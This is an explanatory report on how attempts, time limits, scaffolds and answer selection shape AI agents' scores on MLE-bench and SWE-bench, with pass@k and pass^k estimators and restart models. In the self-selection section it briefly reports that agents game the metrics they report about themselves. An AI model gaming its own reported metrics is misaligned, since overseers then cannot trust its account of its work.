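# Attempts and time limits in tests of AI research and engineering ability

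## What are attempts and time limits in tests of AI research ability?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded tasks, to measure how well AI systems do software engineering and machine learning research. AI developers watch the results partly because a system that is good at this work could help build its successor. A score depends on the system, the number of attempts testers allow, and the time limit for each attempt.

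Allowing more attempts can greatly raise a model's score. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, tested the language model o1-preview on 75 machine learning competitions and counted how often its entry would have won a medal against the human competitors. The model reached medal level in 16.9% of competitions with one try at each, and in 34.1% with eight. The software and tasks were the same in both cases, and each try could last up to 24 hours. A reader who saw only the higher score would think the model twice as able as a reader who saw only the lower one.

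### Agents, scaffolds and attempts

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To fix a bug or train a classifier, it needs a surrounding program, called a **scaffold** (sometimes "harness"), that lets it open files, run programs and read error messages. The scaffold gives the model tools and prompts, and often a search procedure that chooses which earlier solution to work on next. An **agent** is the model and the scaffold together. In the case above, "o1-preview" is short for o1-preview inside AIDE, a scaffold for Kaggle competitions that searches through a tree of candidate programs.

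The choice of scaffold can change a score more than extra attempts do. Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds, each with a 24-hour limit. It won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. Part of the difference is probably that OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or it had generated 500 candidates. Newer models seem to need less of this help. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave several recent models equal time in different scaffolds. With the strongest model, four elaborate published scaffolds had no significant advantage over one long session in a minimal scaffold.

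An **attempt** is one independent run of an agent on a task, started fresh with no notes, code or trained models from earlier attempts. Other terms for an attempt include rollout, trial, sample and seed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests of one of its models, uses "rollouts" for one test and "trials" for another.

An agent may write and test hundreds of candidate solutions within a single attempt, as AIDE does. This counts as one attempt because each candidate can build on earlier ones and the run ends with one submission. Testers may also repeat a test many times without giving the agent more attempts. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition, and the 16.9% is an average over those runs, so it estimates how often a single run would win a medal (usually called pass@1). The 34.1% estimates how often at least one of eight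 runs would win a medal (pass@8).

The **time limit** is the longest wall-clock time that one attempt may take. An agent with a 24-hour limit may give up after ten minutes. The clock keeps running while the agent trains models, so a slow training run leaves less time to try anything else.

The **total budget** is everything used on a task across all attempts. Eight attempts of up to 24 hours each can take 192 hours per competition, compared with 24 for one attempt. To compare one attempt with eight at an equal total budget, a tester could give the single attempt 192 hours, or keep it at 24 hours and limit each of the eight to three.

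### Hours, computation, tokens and money

Whether two budgets are equal depends on the unit used to measure them. Wall-clock time is the time between start and finish. Eight day-long attempts take one day of wall-clock time if they run at once on eight machines, and eight days if they run one after another on one machine, but the amount of computation is the same.

Testers often measure computation in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most machine learning models. Chan and colleagues calculated that one attempt at each of the 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so eight attempts at each would take 14,400. GPU-hours measure computation only roughly, because chips differ in speed and an agent may leave a chip idle. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU, they found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried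 to use the extra chip.

Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, measure the model's share of the work. In one pass over the 75 competitions, o1-preview read an average of 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15.0 million, or about 1.7 million read and 0.2 million written per competition.

Chip use and token use can be compared by their cost in money, though prices differ between providers. Brilliantov and colleagues modelled the token cost of 24-hour runs with the language model GLM 5.2. It came to $12.12 for their minimal agent and $1.95 for AiScientist, a scaffold that starts fresh, shorter sessions during a run. Both agents had the same time limit and chips, but the minimal agent's tokens cost about six times as much because it sent its whole growing history back to the model at every turn. Renting the GPU for the same 24 hours costs between $24 and $85, so hardware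 made up most of the total cost for both agents.

### The tasks in SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks taken from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task begins with an issue, typically a bug report or feature request, that a programmer has since resolved. The agent receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.

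On average, the issue is 195 words long and the code has about 438,000 lines. The programmers' own fixes changed about 33 lines, so a good part of the work is finding which code to change.

To grade a patch, the testers apply it and run the project's tests. At least one test failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. The patch counts only if every test passes. The agent does not see the tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which describes a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and sound tests.

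SWE-bench's leaderboard for this subset lists both simple agent loops and systems that make several rollouts and review them, so neighbouring entries may have used quite different numbers of attempts. OpenAI itself stopped reporting scores on the subset in February 2026 because, according to its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to in training.

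### The tasks in MLE-bench

Kaggle is a website for machine learning competitions. An organiser publishes a dataset and a metric, teams submit predictions, and a leaderboard ranks them. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished competitions and chose 75 by hand. They sorted these by the time that an experienced engineer would need for a sensible solution, leaving out the time to train models:

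- 22 are of low complexity (under 2 hours)
- 38 are of medium complexity (2 to 10 hours)
- 15 are of high complexity (more than 10 hours)

The agent receives the description and the data and submits a file of predictions for test examples whose answers it does not have. The predictions must come from a separate machine learning model, not from the agent's own knowledge, and the agent may not look up solutions online.

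The grading program ranks the submission against the competition's real leaderboard, as if the agent had taken part at the time, and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. The medal thresholds depend on how many teams entered.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
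| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

The main score is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the submission earns at least bronze. It reduces a graded result to a pass or a fail. In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent that climbs from 1,000th place to 250th still fails, even though a climb from 205th to 195th would turn a fail into a pass.

In the original setup of OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, each attempt had 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU. The benchmark's code repository still recommends this setup and advises at least three runs of every evaluation because agents' results vary so much between runs. Other time limits and GPUs are allowed, and running times on the leaderboard range from 12 to 36 hours.

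Newer entries on that leaderboard also score far higher than o1-preview. In April 2026 it listed MLEvolve, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 61.3% with a 12-hour limit. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% with 48 hours, from a single run.

### Why developers read the scores as evidence about self-improvement

For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues chose competitions that exercise the everyday skills of engineers at leading AI companies, such as preparing datasets, looking after long training runs and debugging models that perform badly. They wanted to gauge the risk that automated engineers will speed up AI research. They argue that agents able to improve their own training code might advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than people learn to make those models safe. They think a model that solved a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably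 carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks.

OpenAI's system card lists MLE-bench under "AI Self-Improvement" and uses 30 of its 75 competitions. The same chapter includes an internal test that closely resembles SWE-bench. The agent gets OpenAI's own code from before an employee changed it, along with a description of the change, and hidden tests grade the result. OpenAI says the purpose is to find out whether and when models can automate the job of its research engineers.

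A high score on these tests is not enough to show that an AI system could improve itself. Chan and colleagues point out that the competitions in MLE-bench come with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and a clear metric. In real AI research, there is often no clear problem statement, and researchers must also work out which data and metric to use. SWE-bench has a similar bias, because someone has already noticed and described each problem, and Jimenez and colleagues kept only issues that already had a working fix and a test to confirm it. The MLE-bench repository also lists several competitions whose files leak the answers, which makes them easier than they look.

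### Self-selection and oracle selection

Both benchmarks use a hidden grader to tell good answers from bad ones. An agent working on a real problem has no such grader, which matters when it has produced more than one answer and must submit only one.

Entrants on Kaggle can often submit several times a day and get a provisional score back. MLE-bench gives the agent only a tool that checks whether its file is valid, so the agent has to estimate its own score. It usually holds back part of the training data, called the validation set, and measures each candidate answer on that. In **self-selection**, the system picks its final answer using only information it has, such as this validation score. In **oracle selection**, the testers pick the best answer using the hidden test score, which no real user would have. The **selection gap** is the difference between the two results.

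Suppose that an agent has made three submissions in a competition where an accuracy of 87% wins a bronze medal.

| Submission | Validation accuracy | Hidden test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 84% |
| B | 89% | 88% |
| C | 87% | 86% |

Under self-selection, the agent submits A, which scores 84% and wins no medal. Under oracle selection, the submission is B, which scores 88% and wins bronze. The selection gap is four percentage points, although the agent did the same work in the same number of hours in both cases. Validation scores are usually less misleading than this, but the top candidate in a long list ranks first partly because of luck, which does not carry over to the test.

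The divergence has causes besides luck. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes it to agents gaming the metrics they report about themselves, and to using one validation set both to improve solutions and to pick the winner. Over hours of search, the solutions increasingly fit the quirks of that set. Bugs in the agent's code can also inflate validation scores.

The oracle can never do worse than the agent, since it chooses from the same submissions, but the gap varies a good deal. In an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) that *AIRA_2* cites, choosing by test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Brilliantov and colleagues measured a smaller gap for their minimal agent on 14 MLE-bench competitions, with a medal rate of 55.7% under self-selection and 60.4% under oracle selection. When they ran three copies of the agent in parallel and let them exchange messages, the rates were 33.3%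 and 53.0%. All four figures are rough because there were so few competitions.

Selection affects the result even within a single attempt. Chan and colleagues graded GPT-4o's current best solution every hour during a long run and found that its medal count sometimes fell, because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one that it rated as better. AIDE chose the submission in every run, so both the 16.9% for o1-preview and the 34.1% include mistakes of this kind. But the 34.1% counts a competition as a success if any of the eight submissions earned a medal, which can be determined only from the hidden test scores. Someone who ran the agent eight times and submitted one of the results could expect 34.1% only by picking a medal-winning submission every time there was one.

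## How is a score computed from several attempts?

Testers can measure how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds by running eight attempts at every task and counting the tasks with a success. Kulal and colleagues computed pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, this way in 2019. The result depends a good deal on luck, because another eight attempts might solve different tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead ran 200 attempts at each of 164 short programming problems and calculated from these how often a smaller group of attempts would include a success. Chan and colleagues used the same formula for MLE-bench.

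### The pass@k estimator

Suppose a tester runs n attempts at a task, and c of them succeed. If the tester picks k of the n attempts at random, how likely is it that at least one of them succeeded?

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n, k) possible groups. A group without a success consists only of failures, of which there are n − c, so there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The estimate for the task is therefore

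pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k failures, every group of k attempts contains a success and the estimate is 1. The tester repeats the calculation for each task and averages the results.

For example, if two of ten attempts succeed and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%.

Treating the observed success rate as the true rate gives scores that are too low on average. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, this method gives a score for five attempts of 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%. The calculation is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the ten and putting each one back before drawing the next. About 70% of such draws include the same attempt more than once, and a repeated attempt adds no new chance of success.

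The estimator has no such bias. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts in a given group fail is (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of groups with no success is also (1 − p)^k.

For example, a tester runs two attempts with an agent that has a 50% chance of solving the task each time. The agent's true pass@2 is therefore 75%.

| Successes in two attempts | Probability | Shortcut | Estimator |
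|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 75% |

More attempts reduce the shortcut's bias, but Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k. A developer who used the shortcut could therefore raise a model's pass@k by running more attempts without changing k.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. For o1-preview on MLE-bench, with n = 16 runs and k = 8, a competition counts as 50% if one run won a medal, 77% if two did, and 90% if three did. A single lucky run can add half a competition to the total, and at k = 16 it would add a whole one. Chan and colleagues report pass@k only for k up to half the number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a formula for the estimator's variance, which depends on how many attempts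 two random groups of size k have in common. When k is close to n, the groups are nearly identical, so averaging over them does little to reduce the variance.

The formula also assumes that all n attempts use the same settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. The higher temperature helped pass@100 because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. If a developer tunes the temperature separately for each k, the model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different settings.

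Chen and colleagues also measured how much pass@k depends on oracle selection. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with at least one of 100 attempts. When they submitted only one of the 100 attempts, the one with the highest average probability per token, the model solved 44.5%.

### How uneven difficulty affects pass@k

Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@8 scores. Each agent in this table succeeds in 20% of its attempts overall.

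| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 83% |
| 40% on half of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 49% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Extra attempts help only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every MLE-bench competition, its pass@8 would be about 77%, but Chan and colleagues measured 34.1%. If GPT-4o had an 8.7% chance in every competition, its pass@6 would be 42%, but they measured 17.0%. Both agents' successes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of the competitions.

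The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is too high when p is the average over a whole benchmark, but too low on average when p is the observed rate on a single task. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the curve based on the overall average "an upper bound, not a prediction". The true value equals the bound only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows exactly how pass@k depends on task difficulty. For each success rate τ between 0 and 1, let G(τ) be the share of tasks that the agent solves at least that often. Pass@k is a weighted average of G, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) at each τ. At k = 1, all success rates have equal weight. At k = 8, half of the weight falls on success rates below 8.3%, and at k = 100, half falls on rates below 0.7%. A high pass@100 therefore mainly shows that there are few tasks the agent almost never solves. As k grows, pass@k approaches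 the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving.

Changing the number of attempts, k, can reverse a ranking. An agent that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others scores 30% at every k. An agent with a 10% chance on every task scores 10% with one attempt but 57% with eight. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers, reports that training may raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. It recommends that researchers report the whole pass@k curve.

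### Bounds on values that a paper leaves out

Papers often report pass@k for only one or two values of k. Readers can use those scores to set limits on pass@k for other values of k, because each additional attempt raises the score by at most as much as the one before it.

For a single task, the next attempt after k attempts changes the result only if all k have failed and the next one succeeds. The probability of this is p(1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and it never increases as k grows. The same is true of its average over many tasks. Pass@k is therefore concave in k, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies above the curve. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) derives the same pattern of diminishing gains for repeated security assessments.

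The estimates themselves are also concave if they come from the same set of runs. If a tester puts the n runs in random order, the estimate's increase from k to k + 1 is the chance that the first success comes in position k + 1, and this chance never rises as k grows.

For o1-preview, the rise from pass@1 to pass@8 is 17.2 points over seven additional attempts, or about 2.5 points each.

- Pass@2 is between 19.4% and 33.8%. The lower limit lies on the straight line between the two known points, and the upper limit is twice pass@1, since the second attempt cannot add more than the first.
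- Pass@4 is between 24.3% and 34.1%.
- Pass@16 is between 34.1% and 53.8%, because attempts nine to sixteen cannot add more than 2.5 points each.

These limits apply to independent attempts with the same time limit. Extra hours within one attempt may not follow the same pattern, because an agent may work for most of a day before it has anything worth submitting.

### How pass@k grows with hundreds or thousands of attempts

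Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found large gains. The small language model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on competition-style maths problems. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best published single-attempt result was 43%. However, none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

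Many of the curves are nearly straight when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with the formula pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative constants for each model and set of tasks. The formula fit well in most cases, but poorly for one Llama model on formal proofs.

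Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, were puzzled that the average over a benchmark improves roughly as a power of k, the number of attempts. This is much slower than on any single problem, where the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially. That chance is (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of one attempt, so a problem with a 50% success rate has a failure chance of 0.1% after ten attempts.

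The slow improvement in scores with more attempts has been traced to the hardest problems. If an agent's success rates on a benchmark's problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine, and 1% after 99. The agent solves the easy problems almost at once, leaving mostly problems with a success rate below about 1/k. Halving the unsolved share then takes roughly twice as many attempts.

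More generally, let p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and suppose that the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). After a large number of attempts, k, the share of problems still unsolved is the average of (1 − p)^k over these hard problems. Since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p, that average is proportional to k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives this derivation. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild assumptions, showing that a power law in the average implies this density of hard problems. They checked the explanation on data from Brown and colleagues for 128 maths problems, and found that the chance of failure fell exponentially on each problem while the average followed a power law.

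*When More Sampling Hurts* shows that halving the share of unsolved tasks takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, so progress is slower when the exponent b is smaller. Halving it takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, four times as many if b is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many if b is 0.1. If the agent has no chance of solving some of the tasks, the curve levels off below 100% however many attempts the agent makes.

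Researchers want to predict pass@k for large k without running all the attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates on individual problems and calculated the pass@k curve from it. On synthetic data, their error in the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the curve directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) combines a similar fit with a rule that spends more attempts on the harder problems, since these determine pass@k at large k. The rule helped a great deal on synthetic benchmarks with many easy problems and a few very hard ones, but its benefit was hard to isolate on the real datasets.

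MLE-bench shows how hard it is to estimate pass@k for large k from a few published scores. Suppose o1-preview had a 49% chance of a medal in 34% of the competitions and no chance in the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@8 would match the measured values, and its pass@100 would still be 34%. A smooth spread of success rates (a beta distribution with parameters 0.12 and 0.59) also matches both values but implies a pass@100 of about 51%. Results for each competition would narrow this range but not close it, because an agent that wins a medal in 5% of its attempts at a competition has a 44% chance of winning none in 16 runs, which makes the competition look impossible.

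### The expected best of k numerical scores

Many research tasks have a numerical score, such as a classifier's accuracy. The counterpart of pass@k is then the expected best of k: the average, over many groups of k attempts, of the highest score in the group. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an estimator of the same kind is unbiased here. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and call them s(1) to s(n). The estimate is the sum, for i from k to n, of

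s(i) × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that s(i) is the highest score in a random group of k, which happens when the other k − 1 scores all come from the i − 1 scores below it. If every score is either 0 or 1, the result equals pass@k, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

Suppose five runs reach accuracies of 70%, 74%, 78%, 80% and 88%. For k = 2, they form ten pairs. The 88% run is the best in four pairs, the 80% run in three, the 78% run in two and the 74% run in one.

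| k | Expected best of k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% |
| 2 | 82.2% |
| 3 | 84.6% |
| 4 | 86.4% |
| 5 | 88.0% |

Drawing with replacement gives estimates that are too low here as well. Some statisticians may accept this bias. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) points out that a slightly biased estimator can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one if it varies less, because an estimator's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance.

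If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of k attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for k = 2, 1.03 for k = 4, 1.42 for k = 8 and 1.77 for k = 16. Each doubling of k raises the expected best score by less than the one before.

Taking the best of several attempts raises an agent's expected score in proportion to its standard deviation, so agents with more variable scores gain most. An agent with a mean accuracy of 85% and a standard deviation of 2 points has an expected best of eight of 87.8%. An agent with a mean of 86% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points does better on average in a single attempt, but its expected best of eight is only 86.7%.

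A pass mark can magnify this gain or hide it. If a medal requires a score one standard deviation above an agent's mean, the agent has a 16% chance of winning it in one attempt and a 75% chance of winning it at least once in eight. If the medal requires a score three standard deviations above the mean, eight attempts raise the chance from 0.1% to only 1.1%, even though the best score improves by just as much.

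Publishing only the best of several complete passes over a benchmark can also make the result misleading. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the expected maximum of several noisy measurements is higher than their mean whenever they vary. Suppose an agent's medal rate on MLE-bench has a standard deviation of 3 points between complete passes. If its developer makes four passes and publishes the best, the score will be about 3 points too high on average. Users of the agent could not reliably achieve this gain, because it comes from selecting the luckiest pass.

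### The chance that every attempt succeeds

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") for users who need an agent to succeed every time. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n attempts succeed, an unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With two successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 1/45, or 2.2%, while pass@2 is 37.8%. The two measures are equal at k = 1, but as k grows, pass^k never rises and pass@k never falls.

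Pass@k measures whether an agent can find a solution within k attempts, which matters to someone who can recognise the solution. In a conference talk on MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues justified it by arguing that people working on tasks with automatic metrics can run many attempts and keep the best. A researcher looking for a faster way to train a model may need only one success in eight, as long as the check is reliable. Pass^k indicates whether someone can depend on the agent without checking each result, which is closer to what a company needs if it leaves an agent to look after its training runs overnight.

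Unevenness across tasks has the opposite effect on pass^k, raising it. An agent with a 20% chance on every task almost never succeeds eight times in a row, so its pass^8 is close to zero. An agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 20%.

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An agent running on GPT-4o solved 22.2% of the tasks at the hardest level with one attempt, and 8.9% in all three attempts. If it had had the same 22.2% chance of solving every task, it would have solved only 1.1% in all three. The agent was therefore fairly dependable on some tasks, though it failed to repeat many of its successes.

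Estimating pass^k by treating the observed success rate as the true one gives results that are too high on average, because the same success can be counted more than once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, gives both this shortcut and the unbiased formula. For a task with ten successes in 20 attempts, the shortcut gives a pass^5 of 3.1%, while the unbiased formula gives 1.6%.

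Recent models still solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage data analysis tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, the language model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2% at least once (pass@3) and 31.2% in all three attempts (pass^3). It solved 15 tasks every time, 11 once or twice, and 22 never.

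## When should many short runs beat one long run?

Pass@k gives every attempt the full time limit, so the total budget grows with k. If the total is fixed at 24 hours, four attempts get six hours each. Splitting the time this way can raise or lower the chance of success, depending on when in a run the agent tends to succeed. An agent that spends two hours preparing data has to repeat that work in every attempt, but starting over helps more if the agent finds most of its solutions early and then stops making progress.

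### A simple model

The model below was derived for this report from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, and is not a published result about AI agents. Its closest precedent is a formula for randomised algorithms in *Completion Probabilities and Parallel Restart Strategies under an Imposed Deadline* (Lorenz, 2016).

The hazard of success is the rate at which runs that have not yet succeeded do so. At a hazard of 0.05 per hour, such a run has about a 5% chance of succeeding in the next hour. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up over the first t hours. A run of t hours succeeds with probability

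1 − exp(−H(t))

If a tester divides T hours equally among k independent runs, each run fails with probability exp(−H(T/k)). The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − exp(−k × H(T/k))

Splitting a total time T into k equal runs helps if k × H(T/k) is larger than H(T). With a constant hazard the two are equal. At 0.05 per hour, 24 hours give a 69.9% chance of success however the tester divides them. If the hazard falls during a run, H is concave (its graph bends downwards), and splitting helps because the short runs repeat the productive early hours. If the hazard rises, H is convex and splitting hurts.

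Here are two agents with a total of 24 hours each.

| Agent | Cumulative hazard after t hours | One 24-hour run | Four 6-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow starter | 0 for the first 2 hours, then 0.05 × (t − 2) | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Fast starter | 0.1 × √t | 38.7% | 62.5% |

The slow starter has no chance of success in the first two hours of each run, so one 24-hour run gives it 22 useful hours and a cumulative hazard of 1.1, while four six-hour runs give it only 16 useful hours and a cumulative hazard of 0.8. The fast starter accumulates a hazard of 0.24 in its first six hours but only 0.49 in 24, so four six-hour runs give it about twice the cumulative hazard of one 24-hour run.

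Some real agents take a long time to submit anything. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write control programs for simulated robots. On the hardest group of tasks, Kimi-k3 submitted a program in 68% of its two-hour sessions but 10% of its 40-minute ones. At that rate, three independent 40-minute sessions, which also total two hours, would produce at least one submission no more than 27% of the time.

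### How short the runs should be

The fast starter always does better with more splitting. It has a 90.9% chance of success with 24 one-hour runs, and its chance approaches 100% as the runs get shorter. No real agent could keep gaining this way, since reading the task and writing any code takes some time. A more realistic agent might need two hours to start up and then have a falling hazard, with H(t) = 0.1 × √(t − 2) after that.

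| Runs | Hours each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 37.4% |
| 2 | 12 | 46.9% |
| 4 | 6 | 55.1% |
| 6 | 4 | 57.2% |
| 8 | 3 | 55.1% |
| 12 | 2 | 0% |

The best run length is the one with the highest average hazard, H(t)/t. For this agent it is four hours, twice the start-up time. Until then, the hazard is above the run's average, so a few more minutes are worth more in the current run than in a new one. Once the hazard falls below the average, the agent should start again.

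The table also shows that making runs too short is worse than making them too long. Runs that are 50% too long lose about two percentage points, while runs that are 50% too short never succeed.

The best run length may also differ between tasks. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) is about how to choose one restart schedule for a whole set of problems. Benchmark designers also do this when they fix a time limit. Suppose an agent starts slowly on half of the tasks and quickly on the rest. One long run per task gives an average success rate of 52.7%, and four short runs give 58.8%. Choosing the better option for each task would give 64.6%, but the tester would have to know in advance which tasks the agent starts slowly on.

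### Restarts in randomised algorithms

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for Las Vegas algorithms, which make random choices but always give a correct answer when they stop. An unlucky run can last far longer than a typical one. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed that someone who knows the distribution of running times can minimise the expected time by restarting at a fixed interval.

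*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* applies this idea to agents. If a run of t hours succeeds with probability F(t), one success takes 1/F(t) runs on average, or t/F(t) hours in total. The paper uses the smallest value of t/F(t) over all cutoffs t as a measure of how hard the task is.

The distribution of run times is usually unknown, so Luby and colleagues proposed a universal schedule with run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which spends about the same total time on runs of each length. Its expected time exceeds the optimum by at most a logarithmic factor. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) restates this bound on expected time as 192 × ℓ × (log ℓ + 5), where ℓ measures the best achievable expected time. It also includes a proof that no fixed schedule can avoid the logarithmic factor for every distribution.

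This guarantee is too loose to be of much use when the total time is 24 hours. If the shortest run is one hour, the universal schedule fills the day with eight one-hour runs, four two-hour runs and two four-hour runs. The slow starter could succeed only in the four-hour runs, with a total chance of 18.1%, compared with 66.7% in a single long run.

Knowing something about the distribution of running times helps in deciding whether to restart. Lorenz (2017) shows in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* that a median running time below half the mean is enough for restarts to reduce the expected time. Half of all runs finish by the median, so restarting at that point takes two runs on average, and at most twice the median time. If the median is three hours and the mean is ten, restarting every three hours reduces the average time from ten hours to at most six.

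Restarts don't change the expected time if the running time has an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate. They help with heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto distribution, where a few extremely long runs dominate the mean. For log-normal running times, Lorenz proved that some restart time always helps, but the gain is marginal unless the running times are very spread out. A badly chosen restart time can be much worse than never restarting.

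These results are about the expected time to a solution when there is no deadline. An agent on a benchmark has a limited budget, so the chance of success within that budget matters more, and the best restart time may differ. For this case, Lorenz's 2016 paper cites a result by van Moorsel and Wolter that dividing the time among several runs can be optimal only if the hazard is the same at the end of every run. Equal runs always meet this condition, even when the hazard keeps rising and an equal division is the worst division.

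### The trap of averaging over tasks

Testers often plot the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent has solved against the hours it has worked. The curve usually flattens, but that alone is not a reason to restart. The cause could be a falling hazard, which would favor restarting, or just uneven difficulty across tasks, which also flattens pass@k curves.

Suppose that half of the tasks are impossible for an agent, and that it has a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour of solving each of the others. It solves 34.9% of all tasks within six hours and 49.6% within 24. Four six-hour runs would also solve 49.6% between them, because restarting doesn't help with impossible tasks or with tasks that have a constant hazard. A tester who treated the six-hour average as the agent's chance on every task would wrongly predict 1 − (1 − 0.3494)^4, or 82.1%.

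The same curve can come from an agent that does benefit from restarts. Suppose every task is solvable, but in half of its runs on each task, the agent starts with an approach that cannot work and never abandons it. The other runs have a hazard of 0.2 per hour. Each restart gives the agent another chance to pick a good approach, and the prediction of 82.1% is correct.

| Cause of the flat curve | Solved in 6 hours | Solved in 24 hours | Solved by four 6-hour runs | Two 24-hour runs both succeed |
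|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks are impossible | 34.9% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.2% |
| Half of the runs on each task go wrong at the start | 34.9% | 49.6% | 82.1% | 24.6% |

The last column shows how to distinguish the two cases. Repeated runs on the same task tend to end the same way if the difference is in task difficulty, but give mixed results if the difference is between runs.

METR, an organisation, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task explains METR's data fairly well. This is a hazard of failure over the length of a task, whereas the model above uses a hazard of success over the hours of a run. Ord warned in a footnote of a related problem, which is that averaging over easier and harder tasks would make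 the hazard of failure appear to fall even if it is constant on each task.

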